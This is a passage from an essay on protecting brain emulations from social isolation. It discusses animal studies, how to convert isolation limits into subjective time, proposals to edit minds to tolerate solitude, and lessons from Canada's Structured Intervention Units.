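Some animals respond to crude substitutes. In 2004 Ana da Costa and colleagues found that isolated sheep showed less stress when shown a picture of a sheep's face than a picture of a goat's face or a triangle. In 2009 Rachel Kay and Carol Hall transported 12 horses alone, with a mirror or with another horse. The mirror reduced signs of stress, but a live companion worked better. These experiments were short. The isolated flies still lost sleep when they could see, smell and touch other flies through a divider, which suggests that signals alone may not be enough over several days.

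How a companion moves and reacts probably matters too. William Mason and Gershon Berkson reported in 1975 that infant monkeys raised with a moving dummy didn't develop the habitual rocking that was common in those raised with a stationary one. A simulated mouse that smells right but never plays or retreats might be as useless a companion as the drugged rats in Einon's experiments. Before accepting it, an operator could let the emulated mouse choose between the simulated mouse and a compatible emulated one. If it nearly always went to the emulated mouse, the simulated one shouldn't count as social contact.

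### Signs that contact is failing

The chatbot studies suggest measuring loneliness before conversations as well as after them. Suppose an emulated person talks to the same partner every day and rates her loneliness out of 100 before and after each conversation. On the first day her rating falls from 40 to 30, and two weeks later it falls from 55 to 45. Each conversation seems to help by ten points, but she is getting lonelier. A steady rise in the ratings before conversations is a sign that the contact is failing, even if she enjoys it.

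To test whether an animal's need for social contact is being met, one can offer it a new, compatible companion and see how eagerly it responds. *Modulation of social valence by insular cortex activity during acute social isolation* reports that mice sought more contact after a short isolation, mostly at the start of the test, and that they sought less as it went on, perhaps because their need was being met. If an emulated mouse already has a companion but still reacts to a new one like a mouse that has been alone, the first companion probably isn't meeting its need. Novelty also attracts mice, so the operator would have to compare the reaction with that of mice whose companions do meet their need.

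This test can wrongly suggest that an emulation is well after long isolation. *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, a review, reports that short isolation makes animals more sociable but prolonged isolation can make them antisocial. The review puts the change at two weeks or more, but notes that researchers have no agreed cut-off. People may show something similar, since the participants in Tomova's 2020 experiment who were already lonelier craved contact less after ten hours alone. An emulation that stops asking for company may therefore be worse off than one that keeps asking.

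An inspector should check whether the emulation seeks either more or less contact than it did when it had good company. Clinging to every visitor would be a warning sign, and so would ending conversations early or no longer starting them. If the emulation is a person, the inspector should also ask her in private whether she would like to see somebody else, since she may be avoiding one partner rather than company in general.

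## Converting isolation limits into subjective time

An operator has to convert any isolation limit or daily amount of contact into wall-clock time before applying it to a running emulation. The arithmetic is easy but has some odd consequences, and this assumes that isolation and contact should be measured in the emulation's subjective time.

### The formula and today's speeds

Subjective duration *D* is the speed factor *s* multiplied by wall-clock time *t*, added up over every period in which the speed was constant:

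*D* = *s*₁*t*₁ + *s*₂*t*₂ + *s*₃*t*₃ + …

If the speed changes continuously, the sum becomes an integral. A pause adds no subjective time because *s* is zero. Suppose an emulation runs for ten hours at normal speed, three hours at 100 times normal speed and half an hour at 1,000 times, and the operator then pauses it for two days. Its subjective time is 10 + 300 + 500 + 0 = 810 hours, or almost 34 days, most of which comes from the half hour at 1,000 times normal speed.

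| Speed factor | 15 subjective days take | 2 subjective hours of contact take | A 5-second human sentence lasts | A human friend's 8 hours of sleep last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,500 days | 8 days 8 hours | 0.05 seconds | 4.8 minutes |
| 1 | 15 days | 2 hours | 5 seconds | 8 hours |
| 100 | 3.6 hours | 72 seconds | 8 minutes | 33 days |
| 1,000 | 21.6 minutes | 7.2 seconds | 83 minutes | 333 days |
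| 1,000,000 | 1.3 seconds | 0.007 seconds | 58 days | 913 years |

The speed in the last row may be physically possible. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that a brain could run a million times as fast as ours, partly because even our fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only about a half-millionth of the speed of light.

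Today's large brain simulations run slower than real time. Shiu's fly model runs at about 1/300 of real time, and the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku reportedly needed about 32 seconds per simulated second. In 2013 Japan's K computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of a network of 1.73 billion neurons. At that speed, 15 subjective days would take almost 99 years. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware limits for simulating mammalian brains are now memory and the connections between processors, so faster processors alone won't fix this.

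Small networks can already run faster than biological brains. In 2022 Arne Heittmann and colleagues simulated about 80,000 cortical neurons at roughly four times normal speed, and Heidelberg's BrainScaleS-2 chip, which has 512 electronic neurons, runs about 1,000 times as fast as biology. The first emulations of human brains may therefore be slow, and isolation at high speed could become a problem earlier for emulated small animals.

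### Company at different speeds

An emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed reaches a limit of 15 subjective days in about 22 minutes. The program has to end the isolation automatically, because a person could not reliably react in time.

Human company is also hard to provide at that speed. The operator could slow the emulation to normal speed for its two hours of contact and run it at 1,000 times normal speed for the other 22 subjective hours. Those 22 hours take 79 seconds, so a subjective day takes slightly more than two wall-clock hours, and the average speed factor falls from 1,000 to just under 12. Faster hardware could not raise the average above 24 / 2 = 12, because the contact would still take two wall-clock hours. The human partner would also have to talk almost without a break, or the operator would have to pause the emulation whenever the partner slept.

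A fast emulation therefore needs to get most of its company from emulations running at about the same speed. It could still slow to human speed to see a human friend for two hours each subjective week, which would limit its average speed to 84 times human speed.

Slow emulations have the opposite problem. At one hundredth of normal speed, a subjective year takes a century, and a friend with six months to live will die within two subjective days. The emulation could lose everybody it knew before it had spent a subjective week below the contact minimum, so the isolation clock would show hardly any time alone. A long pause can also cause an emulation to lose the people it knows without adding to its subjective time alone.

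So slow or paused emulations of people may also need a wall-clock limit to protect their relationships. For example, a rule could set 30 wall-clock days as the longest an operator may keep an emulation out of reach of the people it names. The emulation should be able to waive this limit, since someone with no living friends might be happy to skip a decade. It should also be able to ask in advance to run at normal speed if a friend becomes seriously ill.

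### An isolation clock

To apply a limit, the operator needs a count that survives everything one can do to a program. Call a subjective day isolated if it contains less than two subjective hours of meaningful contact. Each emulation's isolation clock then records how many isolated days it has had in a row and how many in its recent past. These rules would cover the difficult cases:

- **Speed changes.** The clock follows the formula above, whatever the speed.
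- **Pauses.** A pause adds no isolation, but it doesn't count as recovery either. Otherwise an operator could isolate an emulation for 15 days, pause it for a month and claim that it had rested.
- **Copies.** A copy starts with its parent's count, because it has the same memories and the same changes in its brain. If copies started at zero, an operator could copy an emulation on day 14, delete the original and carry on.
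- **Checkpoints.** A restored emulation gets the count it had when the operator saved the checkpoint, since nothing that happened later has affected that brain.
- **Erased memories.** Deleting an emulation's memories of isolation leaves the count unchanged.

The rule for checkpoints leaves a loophole. An operator could isolate an emulation for 14 days, restore it from a checkpoint, and do this 100 times. Each run would stay within a 15-day limit, but together they would total 1,400 days of isolation. The operator therefore also needs to log isolation time across all runs and copies, as with low-input time, and keep a total that never decreases.

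Suppose an emulation spends ten days alone, the operator makes two copies, and all three then spend four more days alone. Each mind's clock reads 14 days. The project's ledger reads 10 + 3 × 4 = 22 days, because the shared ten days happened only once. Capping the clock limits the risk to each mind, while the ledger shows the total isolation the project causes. An operator who wants to isolate a hundred copies should have to justify that number, much as a laboratory should justify how many animals it uses.

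### Consecutive days and rolling totals

A limit on consecutive days is easy to get around, as New York's prisons showed. *Trapped Inside*, a New York Civil Liberties Union report (Shames and Desgranges, 2019), found that prisoners served over 6,000 solitary confinement sanctions in 2018 directly after a previous one. The prison department's proposal to cap a sanction at 30 days did not restrict these "back-to-backs".

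The state's HALT Act, passed in 2021, closed most of this gap. Monroe County Sheriff's Office's *HALT Act* gives the limits as 15 days in a row and 20 days in any 60. The sheriff's office complains that the law took away a critical tool for controlling violent behaviour, an objection that would rarely apply to emulations. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S2836* (2021), the Senate version, requires that once a person reaches the limit, the prison release them from segregation or move them to a rehabilitation unit with more time out of the cell.

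A 15-day limit alone permits up to 342 days of isolation in a year. Adding the 20-in-60 limit reduces that to 125 days, which is still more than twice the yearly maximum that the Ontario inquest jury recommended, but a rolling total stops a token break from resetting the count. It also fits the evidence that macaques may find a second period alone harder than the first.

For emulations, both the isolation limit and the period over which it is measured have to be in subjective time. Suppose a rule allowed 20 subjective days of isolation in any 60 wall-clock days. An emulation running at one hundredth of normal speed experiences only 0.6 subjective days in that period, so it could remain alone forever without reaching the limit. At 1,000 times normal speed, the same rule would allow only 20 days of isolation in 60,000 subjective days, which is much stricter than intended.

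### Whether subjective time is what matters

A principle from Bostrom and Yudkowsky supports the conversion: when the duration of an experience matters morally, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". Their example is an emulated criminal sentenced to four years in prison. At 1,000 times normal speed, four wall-clock years would be 4,000 years for the prisoner, while four subjective years would be over in a day and a half. Most people would probably find the 4,000-year sentence monstrous, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't argue for the principle.

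Research on animals provides some support. A light that flickers fast enough looks steady. The threshold is about 15 flickers per second for a leatherback turtle, 60 for a human and 146 for a pied flycatcher, a small bird. Perhaps a second contains more experience for the flycatcher than for the turtle. In 2020 Jason Schukraft gave a 70% probability that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally. He argued that we should care how long an experience feels rather than how long it lasts by the clock, just as we care how bad an electric shock feels rather than how strong the current is.

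In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen accepts that experience may run at different rates but doubts that this makes pain better or worse in itself. He answers Schukraft by comparing how long a hand touches a hot stove with how long the burn hurts. We care about how long it hurts, but we can measure that with an ordinary clock. In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen puts the probability that Schukraft is right at 10% to 30%, though he doesn't hold this view firmly.

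Mogensen mainly argues that subjective duration looks unimportant once we say what it consists of. One theory is that time seems slow when our thoughts are fast compared with events around us, as in a car crash. But a headache isn't worse just because you think faster while you have it. Another theory is that experience comes in separate frames, and that more frames make a period feel longer. Mogensen asks why cutting the same pain into more pieces should make it worse. It might if there were unconscious gaps between the frames and a faster mind had shorter gaps, but then the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time, and only up to a point. If each frame lasted 10 milliseconds and each gap 90, closing the gaps would make the pain ten times as bad, not a thousand times.

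The usual reply is a thought experiment in which a computer runs the same recorded life at two speeds. Every thought and feeling is the same, and the person inside can't tell which run she is in, so it seems that neither run can be worse for her. Mogensen replies that experiences can be indistinguishable without being equally bad. For example, a mind with almost no memory could feel a steady pain for one second or for two. One can pair each moment of the shorter pain with a moment of the longer one so that nobody could tell the paired moments apart, but the longer pain is still worse.

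This reply doesn't seem to work for emulations. In a brain, two seconds of pain involve about twice as much neural activity as one, which could explain why they are worse. A slow run of an emulation contains no more activity than a fast one. A reader replying to Mogensen on the Effective Altruism Forum made the same point by imagining two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one twice as fast as the other. Mogensen hasn't shown that a slower run contains more suffering, though he can still insist that experience takes place in real time and that a theory which ignores this is incomplete.

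Pauses make his position harder to defend. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, repeat Shiller's question of whether an experience stretches over the gap when somebody pauses the computation partway through for 1,000 years, or whether the subject feels nothing. A commenter on Mogensen's summary points out that slowing a processor's clock lengthens the wait between steps, not the steps themselves. If the subject feels nothing during a wait, a slow emulation is one with many short pauses. Anyone who thinks slowness prolongs suffering then has to explain why a long pause doesn't, or accept that it does.

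Mogensen mentions that consciousness might work like a modern screen, which holds each picture until the next replaces it. On a similar view, an emulation paused in misery might remain in misery throughout the pause. This is unlikely, since nothing is happening in the emulation, but operators should still begin planned pauses while it is asleep or content, because doing so takes little effort.

The dispute is about how bad an experience is, not how much isolation damages a brain. If neurons take two days to adjust to lost input, an accurate emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed will make the same adjustment in under three minutes. A limit meant to prevent damage therefore has to use subjective time, even if Mogensen is right.

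For suffering, one can give weight to both views. Suppose somebody is 20% confident that subjective time counts and 80% confident that wall-clock time does. Fifteen subjective days at 1,000 times normal speed then count as 0.2 × 360 hours + 0.8 × 0.36 hours, or about three days. At one hundredth of normal speed, they count as 0.2 × 15 days + 0.8 × 1,500 days, or 1,203 days. Even someone who leans towards wall-clock time should therefore not dismiss fast isolation as 20 minutes of discomfort. Slow isolation is a second reason for adding a wall-clock limit.

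### Hours, sleep cycles and memory

The formula measures subjective time as simulated brain time, which can differ from how long a period seems. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) notes that novelty and the number of events both change how long people think something lasted. The Army's isolated volunteers overestimated their first hours in the dark, but Beatriz Flamini greatly underestimated her 500 days in a cave. One theoretical preprint, *Entropic Time, Psychophysics, and Deformed Neural Dynamics* (2026), claims that subjective duration depends on how fast the brain enters new states, so time with little novelty should seem shorter. An operator could use this to argue that empty days should count for less, but counting them that way would reward the operator for making the isolation emptier.

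The brain's own rhythms aren't a reliable clock either. Isolation slows the alpha rhythm, so a program that counted a day as a fixed number of cycles would record 15 days as 13.5 if the rhythm fell from ten cycles per second to nine. The clock should use the simulation's time steps, after someone has checked that the emulation's reactions and rhythms in normal company take as long in simulated time as they do in the original.

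Harm might also depend on sleep cycles. Studies of isolated people and animals can't easily separate the effect of hours from the effect of nights, because their subjects sleep every day, but an operator could do so by running an emulation that never sleeps. Fifteen ordinary days contain about 240 waking hours, which a sleepless emulation reaches in ten days. A cautious rule would end the isolation after 15 days or 240 waking hours, whichever comes first, and count a recovery day only if the emulation is awake for its two hours of company.

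The harm from isolation may not depend only on how long an emulation remembers it lasting, so erasing the memory might not undo the harm. In a 2010 study, Justin Feinstein and his colleagues showed sad film clips to five patients with severe amnesia, who stayed sad after they had forgotten the clips. An emulation might likewise remain anxious or avoid company without knowing why, and it would be harder to help because it couldn't say what had happened to it.

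## Judging proposals to edit minds so that they tolerate isolation

Providing company and limiting time in isolation cost money, so an operator may want to avoid both. If isolation hurts because of certain circuits in the brain, the operator could change those circuits and leave the emulation alone indefinitely. Prisons can't do this to prisoners with any precision, but an emulation's circuits are stored as data that the operator can edit.

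### Editing, selecting and resetting

The most direct method is to alter the emulation's parameters, for instance by weakening the connections that make solitude unpleasant. This requires knowing which connections those are.

Selection doesn't require that knowledge. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by emulations, in which employers copy the few people whose emulations work best. Most emulations there descend from people who put up with long hours and with being copied. An operator could select for solitude in the same way, by making many slightly different copies, isolating them all and keeping those that don't complain.

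A third route is to reset the emulation before it becomes distressed. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, whose makers keep returning her to earlier, more productive states. Drawing on Hanson, they suppose that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. Makers could likewise reset an isolated emulation every evening to a checkpoint saved after a weekend with friends, so every day alone would seem like the first. Restoring the whole brain also undoes changes that deleting memories might leave behind.

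Selecting copies that don't complain about isolation can keep those that hide their distress, and the test itself causes distress. In a hypothetical example, an operator isolates 1,000 varied copies for five subjective days each. Fifty don't mind, 150 are miserable but don't show it, and 800 ask to leave. The operator keeps the 200 that didn't complain, but three quarters of them are miserable, and the test has caused 4,750 days of distress. Repeating the test on the 200 won't help if it still measures only complaints.

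### What researchers have changed in mice

Neuroscientists have found several groups of cells in mice that an editor might target. Matthews, Nieh and colleagues (2016), in *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, studied dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe, the brainstem region that also contains the serotonin neurons from the experiments on control. Spending 24 hours alone strengthened the excitatory connections onto these dopamine neurons. The researchers also used light to switch the neurons on in mice that lived in groups. These mice spent more time near another mouse, but when no other mouse was present, they avoided the place where the neurons had been switched on. Activating the neurons therefore seems to be unpleasant and to make mice want company.

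Switching the neurons off had no detectable effect on how much group-housed mice sought company. In mice that had spent a day alone, it reduced the time they spent near another mouse. But Matthews and colleagues switched the neurons off only during the test after the isolation, so the experiment can't show whether doing so earlier would have made the day alone less unpleasant.

The hypothalamus contains something closer to a gauge of social need. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) found one group of neurons there that is active while a female mouse is alone and whose activity drops quickly when she rejoins a companion. Another group is active during the reunion and inhibits the first. Activating the "isolation" neurons made group-housed mice seek more contact and avoid the chamber where the neurons were activated.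 Inhibiting these neurons before a reunion made isolated mice seek less contact than they usually would.

Liu and colleagues also quieted these neurons without providing company. Mice that ran 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth sought less contact afterwards, while running through a bare tunnel made no difference. In recordings, the soft touch inhibited more than 90% of the isolation neurons. An operator who monitored only these neurons might therefore conclude that soft cloth was an adequate substitute for company. Harlow's cloth dummies also calmed isolated monkeys, but the monkeys' social behaviour remained clumsy.

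Isolation in these two experiments lasted days at most. Zelikowsky, Hui and colleagues (2018), in *The neuropeptide Tac2 controls a distributed brain state*, isolated male mice for two weeks. The mice became aggressive, reacted more strongly to electric shocks and stayed frozen after a threat had gone. None of these changes appeared after only 24 hours of isolation. The two weeks of isolation also raised the activity of the gene *Tac2* in many parts of the brain. The gene produces a signalling molecule, and the drug osanetant blocks that molecule's receptor.

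Mice that received osanetant every day of their isolation did not become aggressive or stay frozen, even though the researchers tested them without the drug. Isolation also made mice react more strongly to shocks, and the daily drug reduced this effect, but not significantly. Other mice received the drug only after isolation, 20 minutes before each test, and it reduced all three effects. The groups were small, often six mice each.

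Different brain regions controlled different effects. Blocking the receptor in one part of the hypothalamus stopped the aggression but not the prolonged freezing, while blocking it in part of the extended amygdala stopped the prolonged freezing but not the aggression. In the central amygdala, the drug also reduced freezing while the threat was present, a response that isolation hadn't changed. An edit there could therefore make an emulated mouse less able to respond to danger in general.

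According to Caltech, where the study was done, humans have a similar *Tac2* system. In clinical trials for schizophrenia and panic disorder, patients tolerated osanetant well, but it wasn't effective enough. It has not been shown to relieve loneliness in people.

All these interventions changed what mice did, but the experiments don't show whether the mice minded being alone any less. The tests of *Tac2* measured fighting, freezing and other reactions, and the experiments that silenced neurons measured how much mice sought company. The wish for company and the unpleasantness of lacking it may depend on different connections. In *Separable dorsal raphe dopamine projections mimic the facets of a loneliness-like state*, Lee, Matthews and colleagues (2025) stimulated three branches of the dorsal raphe dopamine neurons separately. Stimulating the branch to the central amygdala made mice more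 sociable without making them avoid the place where they were stimulated. Stimulating a branch to another part of the amygdala did make them avoid it. If an operator cut the first branch and left the second, an emulated mouse might stop seeking company and still suffer without it.

### No distress, no victim

If an edit removed the distress, the edited emulation would have no grounds for complaint, on the view that only experiences can make a life go well or badly. Needing little company isn't a defect in itself, since golden hamsters live alone and some people do so happily. If it is acceptable to emulate a hamster and leave it alone, it is hard to say why giving an emulated mouse a hamster's social needs would wrong the mouse.

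Philosophers have had a similar argument about farm animals. Hens born blind because of a mutation reportedly cope better with crowding than sighted hens. If welfare is all that matters, farmers should perhaps breed blind hens, yet most people find the idea repugnant. Paul Thompson called this conflict the "blind chicken problem" in 2008. Bernard Rollin accepted in principle removing a hen's urge to build a nest, as long as the changed birds were no worse off than their parents, but he thought it better to improve the housing.

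Adam Shriver went further in 2009 and proposed engineering livestock that would feel pain without minding it. Pain has a sensory part, which lets an animal sense where and how badly it is hurt, and an affective part, which makes the pain unpleasant. Experiments on mice suggested that engineering might reduce the unpleasantness while leaving animals able to notice injuries.

Shriver's proposal is a second-best solution. People keep buying meat from factory farms, and if those farms will exist anyway, it would be better for their animals to suffer less. This argument is serious for hens but much weaker for emulations, because no industry yet depends on isolating them, and an operator who can't provide company can pause the emulation until company is available. Critics of Shriver's approach also worry that engineered animals would get worse housing, because farmers would have one less reason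 to improve it.

Clare Palmer pointed out in 2011 that a hen bred to be blind is not worse off than she would otherwise have been, because without the breeding programme a different hen would have hatched. It is therefore hard to say whom the breeder has harmed. But if an operator edits a running emulation to remove its need for company, the edit changes an individual who already exists. Starting a new emulation with the edit already in place is a harder case, because it is unclear whether an unedited version would have been the same individual.

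### Contentment that somebody else arranged

People's satisfaction can be a poor guide to how well they are doing. An adaptive preference is one that somebody forms because their options are limited, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. About 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did. Sen thought the widows complained less because they had learned to expect so little, not because they were healthier.

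Adapting isn't always bad. Someone who loses the use of her legs and comes to love swimming has adapted, and nobody should tell her that her enjoyment is false. Editing an emulation to tolerate solitude is different because the operator limits the emulation's options, changes its preferences to fit them, and keeps the savings.

Besides relieving loneliness, friends provide news, correction and protection. An emulation edited to tolerate isolation would still lack these if it knew nobody. Even someone who thinks that only experiences matter would count this as a loss, because these things are useful.

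An edit may also change who the emulation is. Tony Tang and colleagues found in 2009 that the antidepressant paroxetine made patients more extraverted and less neurotic than a placebo did, but most people wouldn't say that such small changes had made the patients somebody else. But suppose that after an edit, an emulated mother no longer misses her children, wonders how they are or feels anything when they call. Her children might reasonably say that they have lost her, even if she is comfortable. Nobody knows whether an edit could remove the pain of being apart from people without also removing the attachment to them.

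Resetting an emulation to the same checkpoint every evening avoids changing its character, but the emulation never finishes a book or gets to know a new colleague. When it finally keeps a day, its friends may be years older. Bradley and Saad count the deletion of whole copies among the serious wrongs done to Emma. Losing a single day may be more like a blackout than like dying, but losing a thousand in a row means losing a large part of a life.

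### The dispute over willing servants

If an operator designed an emulation from the start to be content alone, the objection that somebody had taken its preferences away might not apply. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends designing robots that want to serve people. Petersen argues that this differs from slavery, which forces people to do what they don't want to do, because a robot that loves doing laundry gets what it wants. The robot didn't choose that desire, but people don't choose the desires they get from evolution and upbringing either.

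Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza test this view with an imaginary spacecraft called Sun Probe, which Bradley and Saad discuss. Sun Probe is conscious and as intelligent as a person. Its makers have given it a deep wish to dive into the sun and send back data. It knows this and is delighted. Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that if the mission is trivial, Sun Probe lacks self-respect because it doesn't value its own life enough. They also think such a being should be able to reflect on its values and change them. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that designing AI systems with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

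A defender of Petersen could reply that a servant may think carefully about its life and still like it. Parents often put their children's interests before their own, and we don't usually accuse them of lacking self-respect. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but only if the servant can really change its mind. An operator who removes a mind's need for company would also have a reason to remove its doubts about the edit.

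The dispute matters less for emulated people than for robots. Bradley and Saad point out that Emma can't be wholeheartedly content from the outset, because her makers have to produce that contentment through long training and correction. An emulation of a particular person also starts with that person's friendships and wishes. Even if Petersen is right about robots, his argument doesn't justify an operator removing a wish that somebody already has. The nearest equivalent of his laundry robot would be an emulation of a person who had always liked being alone. Creating one seems more defensible than editing a sociable person. But Michel Siffre chose his cave and still became severely depressed in it, so such an emulation would also need a working exit.

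Asking the edited emulation to consent doesn't solve the problem, since the edit may be why it agrees. Bradley and Saad add that consent needs stronger evidence when a procedure mainly benefits others. Doctors require stronger evidence of consent from someone who wants to give a kidney to a stranger than from someone having routine treatment.

The power to edit is also dangerous in itself. Chomanski imagines a device, implanted in an embryo, that would let one man control the resulting person's moods and intelligence. He thinks that creating the child would be permissible if everyone could be relied on to act justly, and clearly wrong if people regularly abused such power. Real operators fall between these two cases. Two hours of company in a sixteen-hour waking day leaves an eighth less time for solitary work, and a single edit removing the need for company could recover that time in every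 copy. If that edit succeeded, operators would next remove boredom and the wish for a day off. Bradley and Saad note that Emma's makers have a reason to prevent the appearance of suffering, which can be cheaper than preventing the suffering.

### Distinguishing less suffering from less complaint

Doctors have already had to make this distinction. Curare, a drug that paralyses the muscles, keeps patients still during surgery, and some doctors thought that it might also dull the mind. In 1947 Scott Smith and his colleagues reported an experiment in which Smith took enough curare to be completely paralysed, without anaesthetic. Once he could speak again, he described what had gone on around him the whole time.

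An edit for solitude could have the same effect as curare, so an operator's claim that it works should have to pass several tests:

1. **Avoidance.** Let the emulation learn that one room means being alone and another means having company, and make the second harder to reach. An edited emulation that still works hard to get there probably still needs company. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence of comfort, because the edit may have removed the motivation and left the misery.
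2. **Relief.** In 2009 Tamara King and colleagues gave rats pain relief in one chamber and not in another. Rats with injured nerves came to prefer the first chamber, and uninjured rats didn't, which revealed pain that the injured rats weren't otherwise showing. An operator could leave the edited emulation alone in two rooms in turn and briefly switch off the pathways for unpleasant feelings in one of them. If it later prefers that room, and an emulation in good company shows no such preference, solitude is still unpleasant.
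3. **Other complaints.** The emulation should still object to a bitter taste or bad news. If it has stopped objecting to everything, the edit has probably cut off its complaints in general.
4. **Reversal.** Undo the edit, keep the memories and ask an emulated person what the time alone was like, as Smith's colleagues could ask him. She might misremember, but a report of silent misery should end the project.

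Measuring stress hormones is a poor substitute for these tests. *Stress Varies Along the Social Density Continuum*, a review, reports that isolation strongly changes the behaviour of adult rodents without appearing to raise their corticosterone. The tests also have to last long enough to detect delayed effects, since the changes Zelikowsky and colleagues found after two weeks were absent after a day. Testing whether an edit prevents suffering means isolating an emulation that may suffer, so an operator should start with minutes of isolation and stop at the first bad result.

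### When an edit might be acceptable

The easiest edit to defend is one that corrects an error in the emulation. When Zelikowsky and colleagues raised *Tac2* levels in group-housed mice and also activated the neurons that produce it, the mice became aggressive and stayed frozen after threats, as if they had been isolated. One wrong parameter might similarly make an emulation feel isolated even when it has good company. Changing the parameter to match the original brain would be treatment, and the emulation should still get as much social contact as it would have without the edit.

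An emulated person might also ask for an edit. Suppose she wants to run a space probe a full day's message time from Earth, with a computer that has room for only one mind. Forbidding her to make the journey less lonely would be paternalistic. But she should make the request while she has good company and could refuse without losing anything, because somebody who asks after a month alone may only want the pain to stop. She should try the edit briefly first, and somebody who gains nothing from it should explain what it may do to her attachments. At agreed intervals, the program should restore her original settings long enough for her to decide whether to continue. If she no longer wants the edit, she needs a way out of the solitude, which on a distant probe may mean being paused until she can have company.

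An emulated mouse can't make such a request. An edit that passed the tests might still be worth using alongside company, for example to calm a mouse that panics whenever its companion is briefly away, but it shouldn't replace company. An operator who needs an animal that can live alone could emulate a hamster instead.

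## Writing the minimum and checking compliance

An operator who is not allowed to edit out an emulation's need for company has to provide company, and someone outside the project has to be able to check that this happens. Canada's prisons have tried something similar since 2019, with a daily minimum of human contact, compulsory records and independent reviewers. The results were poor, but they show where a rule for emulations would probably fail.

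### Canada's daily minimum

Canada's Parliament replaced administrative segregation with Structured Intervention Units in 2019, the same year two appeal courts ruled against segregation. Staff must give each prisoner in a unit the chance to spend at least four hours a day outside the cell, including two hours of meaningful human contact, between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. The duty does not apply if the prisoner turns down the chance or disobeys safety instructions, or if there is a riot, fire or similar event. Staff must record every refusal. A prisoner who got both minimums would not be in solitary confinement as the Mandela Rules define it.

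The government appointed a panel to monitor the units, but Doob and Sprott (2020) report that its mandate ran out before the prison service gave it any data. The criminologists Anthony Doob and Jane Sprott then analysed the service's records as volunteers. The service replied that its own data were faulty and that Covid had caused the problems. A second analysis found that the problems had started before the pandemic.

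Sprott and Doob (2021), in *Solitary Confinement, Torture, and Canada's Structured Intervention Units*, looked at 1,960 stays from the units' first ten months. In 79% of them, the prisoner missed the full four hours on at least half the days, and in 38.9% the prisoner missed them every day. In 56%, the prisoner missed the two hours of contact on more than half the days.

The study classed 28.4% of the stays as solitary confinement, and another 9.9%, which lasted at least 16 days, as treatment that the Mandela Rules prohibit. A stay counted only if the prisoner got less than the full four hours out of the cell every day and averaged no more than two. The true share could be lower, because that average can include days with more than two hours out, or higher, because the method leaves out anyone who spent three hours a day alone in a yard.

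Refusals explain only part of the shortfall. In about half of the stays, there was at most one day when the prisoner refused to come out at all. In 11% of stays, this happened on most days. The refusal data didn't cover shorter outings that prisoners turned down.

A renewed panel, which included Doob and Sprott, published its last findings in the Structured Intervention Units Implementation Advisory Panel's *Solitary Confinement and the Structured Intervention Units in Canada’s Penitentiaries* (2024). Its figures for long stays can be compared with the earlier ones:

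| Stays of 16 days or more | November 2019 to September 2020 | January 2022 to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stays | 1,032 | 2,804 |
| Missed four hours out of cell on over three quarters of days | 63% | 55% |
| Missed two hours of contact on about half of days or more | 52% | 47% |

The panel concluded that the situation was not improving. The later figures are slightly lower, although the two reports define long stays a little differently. But the figures did not improve within the later period, since they were 57% and 48% in the first half of 2024. Stays of more than 60 days were about as common in 2023 (33.7 per 1,000 prisoners) as under the old segregation regime in 2017–18 (33.2 per 1,000). One man had been in a unit for 594 days in a row.

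In 135 of the long stays in the first year, prisoners rarely missed their four hours, and 134 of those stays were in the Prairie region. Either the Prairie prisons showed that the minimum is achievable, or they recorded time differently.

Independent reviewers can order a prisoner's release from a unit, but they don't review the length of a stay until about day 60, and then have 30 days to decide. They let the prisoner's isolation continue in 89% of 537 decisions. One reviewer never ordered a release in 62 cases, while two others ordered release in 38% of theirs. Of 41 prisoners whom reviewers ordered released, 15 were still in a unit more than 60 days after the referral. The panel adds that only 5 of 173 prisoners whose isolation reviewers let continue remained that long. The 15 late releases are a serious problem on their own, but the comparison is unfair because it covers only people with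 a single review, and anyone who stayed much longer would have had another.

The panel's mandate ended in December 2024, according to Public Safety Canada's *Structured Intervention Units and the Implementation Advisory Panel*. The Correctional Service of Canada still counts new placements, and its *SIU Authorizations* (2025) reports 740 in the first three months of 2025, compared with a quarterly average of 722 in 2023–24. These counts don't measure how long anyone spent out of a cell.

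### Offers, short breaks and new names

The Canadian law requires that prisoners have an opportunity for time out of the cell, and the prison service relied on the word "opportunity" when it rejected the 2021 findings, according to VICE World News' *Canada is torturing inmates with solitary confinement study says*. In 2023–24 the service reported that staff had offered time out of the cell on 94.9% of the days when prisoners were available for it, but that prisoners left their cells 32.1% of the time. An offer could mean standing alone in an empty yard at −20°C, or joining a prisoner who might attack. A rule for emulations should therefore count only contact that took place.

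But an emulated person must be free to refuse company. If she does, the day should still count as isolated, but not as a breach by the operator. After three such days in a row, someone independent of the operator should ask her in private why she refused and whom she would rather see. Three is arbitrary, but without such a check an operator could comply by repeatedly offering a visitor she dislikes.

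Short breaks between stays can also postpone outside review, because each new stay restarts the count. On one day in March 2024, 72% of the prisoners in the units had been in one before. Among those with several stays, 40% had started a new one within four days of leaving. The prison service promised to track transfers to a different unit within five days. It dropped the plan to automate this tracking but marked the task "Completed".

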